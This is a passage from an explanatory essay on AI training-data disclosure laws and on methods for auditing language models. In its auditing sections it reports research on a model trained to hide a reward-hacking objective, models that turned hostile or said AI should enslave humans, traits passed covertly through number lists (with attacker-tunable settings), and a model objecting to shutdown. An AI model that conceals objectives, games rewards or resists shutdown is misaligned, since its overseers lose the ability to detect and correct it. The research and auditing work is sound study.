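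OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs. It says that OpenAI cleans data using "a variety of techniques" to improve "performance and accuracy". That description could apply equally to C4's word list, GPT-3's quality filter or the removal of biology papers. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) answers the question about purpose by saying that the company's datasets further its mission to unite emotional intelligence with "raw intelligence". Neither answer shows whose writing the company kept or threw away.

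Jacqui Irwin, who authored the bill, wanted consumers to be able to "compare competing systems", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. OpenAI's summary doesn't allow a comparison even between two of OpenAI's own models. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that many developers seem to have been waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic would post, and expects those developers to follow the two companies' example.

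xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued on 29 December 2025 to have the law blocked. Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the judge as finding "a distinct possibility" that xAI would prevail, but an injunction requires a likelihood. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)* (2026) quotes the order's complaint that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

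xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The appeal concerns only whether California may enforce the law against xAI while the case continues. Bernal has paused the main proceedings in the meantime, so no court has yet ruled on whether the law is constitutional, and developers still have to comply.

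The law sets no penalty of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the state to enforce the law through a general statute against unfair competition. The law also does not define how detailed a high-level summary must be, and as of January California's attorney general had not issued guidance.

### The European summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty began.

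The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as "a common minimal baseline". The six-page template covers the developer and the size of the data, then each type of source, and finally how the developer respects opt-outs and removes illegal content.

Enforcement has led developers to publish summaries of their training content. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively in January 2026 and found five, none of them from the largest developers. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 on 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and had found 80 by early December. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began.

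OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, is a fair test of how much such summaries contain. The table compares it with what a reader would need to examine the value choices at each stage.

| Decision | What a reader would want to know | What the summary gives |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Which sites, and how much text from each | Common Crawl, without saying which crawls, and kinds of site, such as government resources |
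| Quality filter | The criterion, the cut-off and what it removed | Filtering "for quality and safety" |
| Tokenizer | Its training text and vocabulary size | Nothing |
| Proportions | The share of each source and language | "Strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of EU languages |
| Text by other models | Which models wrote it, and how much | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models, without amounts |
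| Preference data | Who judged, and by what instructions | Nothing about judges, though professionals helped to create examples of office work |

The figure for size is just as imprecise. The template offers three bands for text, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. OpenAI ticked the top band, which covers both 11 trillion tokens and 100 trillion.

Some of the information in the summary reflects decisions about whose interests count and is plain enough to act on. Site owners learn that OpenAI's crawler is called GPTBot, that OpenAI designed it to obey robots.txt, and that the company also takes steps to apply refusals to datasets it gets from others. ChatGPT users learn that OpenAI may train on their conversations unless they opt out. According to the summary, OpenAI also uses the US government's list of notorious piracy markets as a signal when it excludes sites.

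Other entries are hard to interpret. The summary dates the crawled data from about March 2013, but the California summary dates OpenAI's data collection only from about 2018. The earlier date may refer to old pages that someone else archived, but neither document explains the difference.

This is partly because the template has no field for a quality filter's criterion, the weight of each source or the people who judged the answers. A company can complete it conscientiously and still leave those decisions out. The template does have a field for the most relevant domain names, where OpenAI listed only kinds of site. According to the lab's August review, no developer had named the specific websites it crawls. Most also didn't say which version of Common Crawl they used. Common Crawl publishes an index of the addresses in each crawl, so knowing the version would let anyone check whether a page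 was available to the developer.

The lab also objects to noncommittal wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may" use a certain method to filter illegal content. Google published one document for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, while Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate summaries for related models, which often differ in important ways.

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades the summaries on transparency and usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the method, which consists of 242 questions about qualities such as clarity, completeness and accessibility. Only the French company Pleias got an A+ on both. Apertus got an A and an A+. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and no summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta scored above C+ on either. The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it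 could find none.

The graders helped to define good practice and interpret the law strictly, so a court or the Commission might be more lenient. Even by their standards, several small developers filled in the same form well, which suggests that the form doesn't require vague answers. That is easier, though, for a developer that deliberately chose open data and has few lawsuits to fear.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which compares how much AI companies disclose, reached a similar conclusion in its December 2025 edition, before either rule had taken full effect. As Orr reports, it found that the makeup of training data remained among the most opaque aspects of AI systems, especially how companies acquire the data and what characteristics the data have. Companies do publish rules for their crawlers. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for instance, quotes Anthropic's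 statement that its crawler follows robots.txt and doesn't open password-protected pages. Site owners can learn from this how to refuse the crawler, but the statement doesn't disclose which of the remaining pages Anthropic looks for.

### Contents without reasons

Orr thinks more detailed lists would not solve the problem. Knowing what a dataset contains reveals little about why someone chose that material or how anyone could contest the choice, and the reasons determine whose interests the dataset protects. For example, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run their own crawlers, and outsiders don't know how these rank pages. People can criticise Common Crawl's preference for well-linked sites only because the organisation explained its ranking. Orr borrows the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's phrase "transparency theater" for disclosures that satisfy a rule without making anyone accountable.

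A novelist who wants to know whether a company used her book needs a list of titles, not the company's reasons. For value choices, Orr is right that a list of contents is not enough, but asking for reasons has limits too. California already asks developers why they cleaned their data, and got the answer "performance and accuracy". A stricter regulator would get longer answers, but lawyers would write them after the event. Ward's politician could also have given an excellent reason for his vote on care for the elderly.

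Kleinberg and colleagues would avoid the difficulty by relying less on testimony and more on experiments. If an auditor can rerun the training with and without a filter, the company's account of the filter matters less. The experiment shows the effects of the company's decision, but it can't show what the developer knew when making it. Notes and test results from the time would help establish that. For example, if a trial run before the company adopted the filter showed that it removed two fifths of the pages in one dialect, the dated results would be better evidence than any statement of purpose.

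The companies' first reply is that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (1)* (2025) reports that xAI calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. This argument is plausible for decisions such as mixture weights. The Olmo team trained a swarm of models to find its weights, and a competitor who copied them would save that effort. The argument is much less plausible for how many judges a company hired, where they lived or how often its filter rejects pages in each dialect, since rivals would gain little from learning these facts.

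Courts may more readily accept a company's claim of secrecy when the information is more useful. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that companies can more easily claim secrecy for a specific recipe than for a general description, because the description gives less away. Sokhansanj argues that xAI's case is weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted summaries without apparent difficulty. The vagueness of those summaries therefore helps California defend its law but limits what the law achieves.

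xAI also argues that California is compelling it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. The state replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, like others that sellers have to make, and MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes its attorney general calling them "classic commercial speech". Bernal provisionally agreed that they were commercial speech. At the November hearing, however, one of the appeal judges asked where the state's power to demand information ends.

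This dispute matters for Orr's proposal. US courts are more tolerant of rules that require "purely factual and non-controversial" disclosures, and Sokhansanj counts it in the law's favour that it covers only sources and technical characteristics, not bias. A law requiring companies to explain why their filters treat dialects differently would probably be harder to defend on those grounds.

Copyright lawsuits give companies another reason to disclose little. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and a summary that listed Reddit among the crawled sites could have become evidence. The AI Accountability Lab found that no summary mentioned any of the sources then in dispute. OpenAI has also opposed requiring developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that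 a company representative pointed to OpenAI's agreements with news organisations and suggested that lawmakers concentrate on particular uses of AI, such as deepfakes.

These objections apply mostly to publication. Kleinberg and colleagues asked at a minimum that firms store their records so that the parties to a lawsuit could obtain them, and a court can order experts to keep what they see confidential. Other laws already distinguish public disclosure from confidential access. California's AI safety law, SB 53, lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish, as Sokhansanj notes. Confidential access would not help the consumers Irwin had in mind, but it could give an auditor the filter thresholds and mixture weights that no company wants to publish.

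The auditor would still depend on what the developer had kept. Neither AB 2013 nor the EU template requires developers to save the pages that a filter removed. If a company has deleted them, nobody can repeat Dodge and colleagues' analysis on its data, even with a court order.

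## Auditing the model: tracing behaviour back to a choice

An auditor who can't get the discarded pages may still get the trained model. Testing its answers can show whom it serves badly, but not which decision is responsible. If a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Swahili than in English, the cause could be the tokenizer, the mixture weights, a filter that removed clinics' websites, or judges who couldn't read Swahili. To tell these causes apart, auditors can retrain the model with one decision changed, estimate which training texts made an answer more likely, or look inside the network for what produced that answer.

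### Training again with one choice changed

An ablation compares two models whose training differed in a single decision. Let M_a be the model trained with option a, M_b the model trained with option b, and B a measure of behaviour, such as the error rate on medical questions in Swahili. Then

effect of the choice = B(M_a) − B(M_b)

An auditor can trace a behaviour back to a choice without understanding the network or believing the developer's account of it. Blank's group, for example, retrained Olmo 3 with the preference labels swapped and so found the cause of its tendency to give in to false claims.

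An ablation shows that a decision made a difference, but only for the model size and other settings tested. It can't show that anyone intended the difference or knew about it. Runs with identical settings but different random starting weights also give slightly different models, so an auditor needs several runs with and without the change to know how much of the difference is due to chance.

Changing only one thing in training is also hard. Tice and colleagues replaced the text about AI with repeated documents, so their filtered model was trained on less text about AI and more often on some other documents. If they had only removed the text, the model would have had less training overall.

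The main obstacle is cost. Each of these runs took 20,000 chip-hours, which would cost $40,000 at $2 an hour. Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so one run of a model with ten times the parameters and twenty times the text would need about four million chip-hours, or $8 million. An auditor needs 11 runs to check ten yes-or-no decisions one at a time, and 1,024 to try every combination. Combinations can matter. For example, 4chan text made a model more abusive without steering but less abusive with it.

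An auditor can avoid some of the training an ablation requires. For their ordinary model, Tice and colleagues started from one that O'Brien's group had already published. Decisions about the last stage of pretraining also take much less computation to test, because the auditor can repeat only that stage. In this study, it covered 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens and would take about 1,800 hours to repeat. But an ablation can only test a decision that someone already suspects, and the other two methods are mostly ways of finding decisions to test.

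### Which texts made the answer more likely?

Data attribution ranks training texts by their effect on a particular answer. Its best-known tool, the influence function, comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017) brought it to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The idea is to ask what would happen if one document z counted slightly more in training. For an answer q, the rate at which the loss on q would change is

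influence(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here the gradient ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z changes as each parameter increases, and ∇L(q) does the same for the answer. The Hessian H describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the parameters move. Extra weight on z would push the parameters in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(z). If the influence is negative, more weight on z would lower the loss on q, so z made the answer more probable.

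For example, suppose a model with one parameter, θ, predicts the same waiting time for every patient. It learned from waits of 1, 2 and 6 hours, with half the squared error as its loss. The best θ is the average, 3 hours, and H is 1. The gradient for the 6-hour wait is 3 − 6 = −3, so giving that record extra weight ε raises the prediction by 3ε. Deleting the record removes its weight of 1/3, so ε = −1/3 and the formula gives a new prediction of 3 − 1 = 2 hours, compared with a true average of 1.5 for the other two waits. With a hundred records, the estimated change would be within 1% of the true one.

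For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, H has about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store, so researchers approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). For an answer in which the model objected to being shut down, the training passages that influenced a small model mostly shared words with the answer, while those that influenced the largest model shared its themes, such as a struggle to survive. A passage's influence nearly disappeared if it mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order.

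The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that the loss has a simple bowl shape around that point. Neither is true of large networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that the estimates can be poor in deeper networks and depend on details of how the network was trained. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that the estimates often differed from the actual effect of leaving out an example and retraining. They were better at predicting how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it only slightly.

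Value choices are harder to trace because they seldom concern one document, and a filter removes millions. Adding up each document's influence assumes that the documents act independently, which fails if they repeat each other. If 500 pages contain the same stereotype, removing any one changes almost nothing because the model still learns it from the rest, so each page's influence is close to zero. Removing all 500 could still change the model a lot. But the formula also works for text the model never saw, so a developer who kept the discarded pages could estimate how they would have changed the model.

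A simpler approach is to look for the same words. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI described in 2025, searches the trillions of tokens behind an Olmo model while the user waits:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that also occurs, word for word, in the training data.
2. Keep the long and unusual stretches, since a phrase such as "on the other hand" matches millions of documents.
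3. Retrieve documents that contain them, and rank these by how closely they resemble the whole conversation.

A word search takes a few seconds and doesn't require calculating influence. It can show, for instance, that a model copied a false date from a particular web page. But a document can contain the same words as an answer without having affected it, and the search tool's developers warn users not to treat matches as causes. The search also misses anything the model learned in one wording and expressed in another. It could not have led Blank and colleagues to the source of Olmo 3's habit.

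### Reading the representation

Auditors who have the parameters can look at the learned representation itself. The usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder, which Movva and colleagues applied to preference data. Here it takes x, the list of numbers at some layer of the language model, and computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))
x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the list b to make the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. Since z has many more entries than x but only K of them are active, each entry tends to specialise. Once the entries have names, such as "flattery" or "Python errors", an auditor can see which are active when a model gives a worrying answer, switch one off and check whether the answer changes.

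Nobody knows which concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check the names they give its features against a correct list. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether the features help with a practical task. They collected 113 datasets in which a classifier has to detect something from a model's internal activity, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They simulated a practitioner who picks the best method for each dataset using separate validation data, first from five standard methods, then with classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features added to the options. With plenty of examples, the new classifiers won on 14 datasets, but adding them slightly lowered average performance on fresh data. They also didn't help when examples were few, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. When the test texts differed from the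 training texts, for example by being in another language, they often did worse than a plain classifier.

All of these tasks start with labelled examples of a known concept. An auditor searching for an unknown tendency has no such examples, so the features could still help with that search, and Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule this out.

A more awkward problem for auditors is that a second sparse autoencoder may find different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on between 5 million and 500 million tokens of a model's activity and compared their features. They counted two features as the same only if their directions in both W_enc and W_dec were closely aligned. For one common design on a small Gemma model, 2% of the features found with 5 million tokens matched those found with 500 million.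 With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. For another design, the figures were 28% and 47%. Some loosely matched pairs had no connection that a reader could see. In one pair, the first feature responded to medical words and the second to mathematical expressions and code.

The autoencoders trained on less data were nearly as good by most measures of quality, so a good reconstruction does not guarantee that the features are the model's own. Ghosh and colleagues also cite Paulo and Belrose, who found substantially different features after changing only the random starting point. (Later work suggests that the unstable features carry little information.) Two auditors could therefore honestly report different features in the same model, and a developer could publish the more flattering list. A claim that rests on a single named feature needs confirmation from a second autoencoder.

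Researchers turned to these tools because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. A neuron is a small unit inside a layer that computes a single number, its activation, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the model's running representation. One neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, the crowding together of unrelated features, which Li and colleagues also relied on in their work with 4chan text.

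In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the original examples, now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. Almost no neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata extends the claim to most neurons in language models, but presents it as a working hypothesis.

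Reactions to the essay were mixed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' workings is understood.

Measurements published in November give the idea some support. An auditor has less to read when few neurons matter at a time. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons for each token in the specialised parts of one Qwen model's layers, and the loss rose by just 2.9%. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models. The share of neurons needed to stay within that 2.9% fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the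 largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so an auditor would have more to read.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model helps to produce the name "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, although the two subjects look unrelated. An existing automatic description of the neuron, based on what activates it, doesn't mention the name.

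Neurons also have an advantage over sparse autoencoders in a dispute. They are part of the model, so two auditors will at least be looking at the same ones, even if they describe them differently. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron before and after further training, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden in the model. Such a comparison can link a behaviour to a stage of training but not, by itself, to a decision within that stage, because a neuron contains no record of the documents that shaped it.

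### A search for a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's test of how well auditors can find an objective that was deliberately hidden in a model. The researchers trained a model to please reward models, even where its users would not want the result. They first trained it on invented documents about research into reward models' biases, such as a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and, finally, to conceal that it was doing so. The model put chocolate into recipes where it didn't belong, and it also exploited biases that were described in the documents but that it had not been trained to exploit.

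Four teams knew only that something might be wrong with the model, and had up to three days to find out what it was. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the model's objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find the objective.

The successful teams combined several methods. They could use sparse autoencoders, search the training data, and try to get the model to reveal what it had been trained to conceal. One way was to have it write the user's side of a conversation, because its training in concealment had covered only the assistant's side. The teams found the explanation for the model's behaviour in the training data. Chocolate in a savoury dish could be a harmless quirk, but documents that describe chocolate as something reward models rate highly show that it belongs to a pattern and give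 the auditor other cases to test.

This is good evidence that conversation alone is a weak form of audit. It shows less clearly which kind of access helped, because the fourth team lacked both the parameters and the data, and four teams are too few to separate the two. The search was also easier than most real ones would be, because the researchers had planted documents that describe the biases in plain English. A tendency that nobody intended may not come from any such documents.

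### Harmless-looking data

Auditors can sometimes see the training data responsible for a behaviour and still not be able to predict the behaviour from it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. All the examples were about code, but the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on eight selected open-ended questions about other subjects. It recommended dangerous things to people who said they were bored and declared that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

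In a control experiment, the assistant's code was the same, but the user explained that they needed insecure code for a class on computer security. That model didn't become hostile, so the flaws in the code were not enough to cause the change. The original model seems to have learned to act like an assistant that would secretly give someone dangerous code, and to have behaved that way elsewhere too. An inspector with a list of forbidden content would treat both datasets alike. A careful reader might notice the deceit in one of them, but few would have predicted that training on it would affect what the model said about slavery.

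*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can pick up a trait even from data with no visible connection to it. The researchers told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded anything that was not a plain list and trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. A teacher with the hostility that Betley's group had found also passed it on, even after the researchers removed numbers with ugly associations, such as 666. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

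A short calculation shows why a common origin matters. Suppose the student has parameters θ and the teacher has θ + εd, where d is the change that made it love owls and ε is small. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on some text change with the parameters. The two models' outputs then differ by about εJd. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, with step size η, its parameters move by ηεJᵀJd. The part of this movement that points along d is proportional to

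d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

which can't be negative. The student moves towards the teacher, or at worst not away from it, whatever the text is about. The calculation says nothing about how far it moves.

That distance is what Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, investigated in open models. LoRA is a cheap method of further training that leaves a model's large matrices W₀ alone and learns a small correction:

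W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, so r, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. The factor α sets its size. Cloud and colleagues had used rank 8 for their open models. Nief and colleagues tried ranks from 1 to 512, as well as full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters. With a teacher that favoured wolves, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 1% of its answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. For other animals the effect peaked at other ranks, a preference for dolphins never transferred, and a Llama model showed no effect.

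The student's behaviour also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before a conversation. These are the shares of answers that mentioned wolves at rank 32:

| Prompt during training | Tested with "You are Qwen" | Tested with no prompt | Tested with "You are ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| No prompt | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

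The preference appears mainly where the prompts match. Nief and colleagues found that most of the effect came back when they switched on the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, and that most of it vanished when they switched the correction on everywhere except at that word.

This is reassuring for developers who use a model's writing in pretraining, because pretraining adjusts all the parameters and a hidden preference didn't survive that in the models tested. It is less reassuring about later training. Cloud and colleagues got their strongest and most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose. Companies that let customers fine-tune a model often use LoRA, and customers will probably use the model with the same system prompt they trained it with. An attacker who knew the settings could aim for the rank and prompt that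 work best. Nief and colleagues mostly studied favourite animals, and leave open whether more serious traits behave the same way.

In the table, the student trained as "ChatGPT" named wolves in almost every answer under that prompt, but in fewer than one in a hundred under Qwen's default prompt. An auditor who tested it only with Qwen's prompt would have concluded that it liked wolves less than the original model did.

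Reading the data is still useful. It would catch the insecure code, which no responsible developer would want a model to write without telling the user. But it would have missed what Olmo 3 picked up from its preference pairs, and people actually use that model. A developer who wants to know what model-written data will teach needs to read the data and also test both the model that wrote it and the model that learned from it.

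### Models with readable parts

Another response is to build the model so that people can read the features again. "Concept Bottleneck Models" (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and a second, often simple, model that predicts the answer from those concepts alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and the answer is how severe the arthritis is. If a doctor sees that the model has missed a spur, they can correct that entry and get a new answer. The formula is again the lender's w·φ(x), but a network has learned how to measure the features that people named.

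On the X-rays, this did not reduce accuracy. On photographs of 200 bird species, an ordinary network was wrong about 18% of the time and the bottleneck models between 20% and 24%, depending on how the two steps were trained. The bottleneck models also need people to label the concepts in the training examples, and someone has to choose the list of concepts, which brings back the value choices of hand-written features. The concept names can be misleading. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that when the first step outputs probabilities, these can carry extra information about the answer, so an entry of 0.83 for "bone spur" may encode something besides bone spurs.

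Reward models are an obvious place to try this. Token search can reveal that one favours "Freedom", but not why it prefers one long answer to another. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid having to label concepts. They train a sparse autoencoder on ordinary text, insert it halfway through a Llama model, discard the later layers and compute the reward as

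r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

where the z's are the autoencoder's features. The weights come from ordinary preference data, and GPT-4o names the features afterwards. A feature it called "harmful actions and advice" has a negative weight, for example. When the researchers enlarged the weight of one feature linked to safety, the rewards of safe answers to risky questions rose and the other rewards hardly moved.

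The version with about 4 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional model nearly twice its size and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. On factual accuracy, it scored slightly below the conventional model and far below GPT-4.1. Two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2 on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues list no conventional models of those sizes, so their results can't be used to tell whether the lower scores are due to readability or size.

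The formula is also much longer than the lender's. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it has about 65,000 features, of which 192 can be active for a given answer. Some of the labels don't fully match what the features respond to. The feature labelled "ethical considerations" responds to advice about privacy, but also to a stock phrase inviting further questions. The feature labelled "derogatory and offensive" responds to a mild joke about an American, a Briton and a German in a bar. An auditor who trusted the first label would think the model was rewarding ethics when it was partly rewarding politeness at the end of a message.

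Preferences can also be summarised as written principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses the method behind written constitutions by deriving the principles from people's choices. A language model reads comparisons and proposes principles that would explain them, a program merges the duplicates, and the principles that best predict the judges' choices become a short constitution that anyone can edit. With constitutions derived from 65 comparisons, GPT-4o predicted new choices about as well as it did without one. This is a weak test, because GPT-4o's default choices already match most of those judges' preferences. When the researchers reversed all the labels, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 66% of the time with a constitution and 27% without, so the principles had captured preferences that differed from the model's defaults. Findeis and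 colleagues stress that the summary loses information and that different constitutions can fit the same data, so a plausible principle does not prove why the judges chose as they did.

It may be better to ask the judges themselves. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) have a language model list reasons for choosing either option in many pairs and condense them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy or respect for tradition. After each choice, a participant sees what the program inferred and can correct it. For instance, if someone picks a quiet film with a famous cast, the program may infer that they love emotional depth, and they can change "love" to "indifferent".

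About 900 people made 20 choices each, half of them between actions in moral dilemmas and half between films. Models limited to the ten named dimensions predicted further choices 8.1 percentage points better for dilemmas, and 6.8 points better for films, than models limited to ten random ones. The study didn't compare them with an unrestricted model, so it doesn't show how much worse predictions get when a model uses only readable dimensions. The loss could be substantial for chatbots, since a set of 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between chatbot answers.

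Letting people confirm or delete the program's inferences raised accuracy by another 4.5 points for dilemmas. For films, accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points, but participants still clearly preferred the summary of their taste that used their corrections to the one that didn't.
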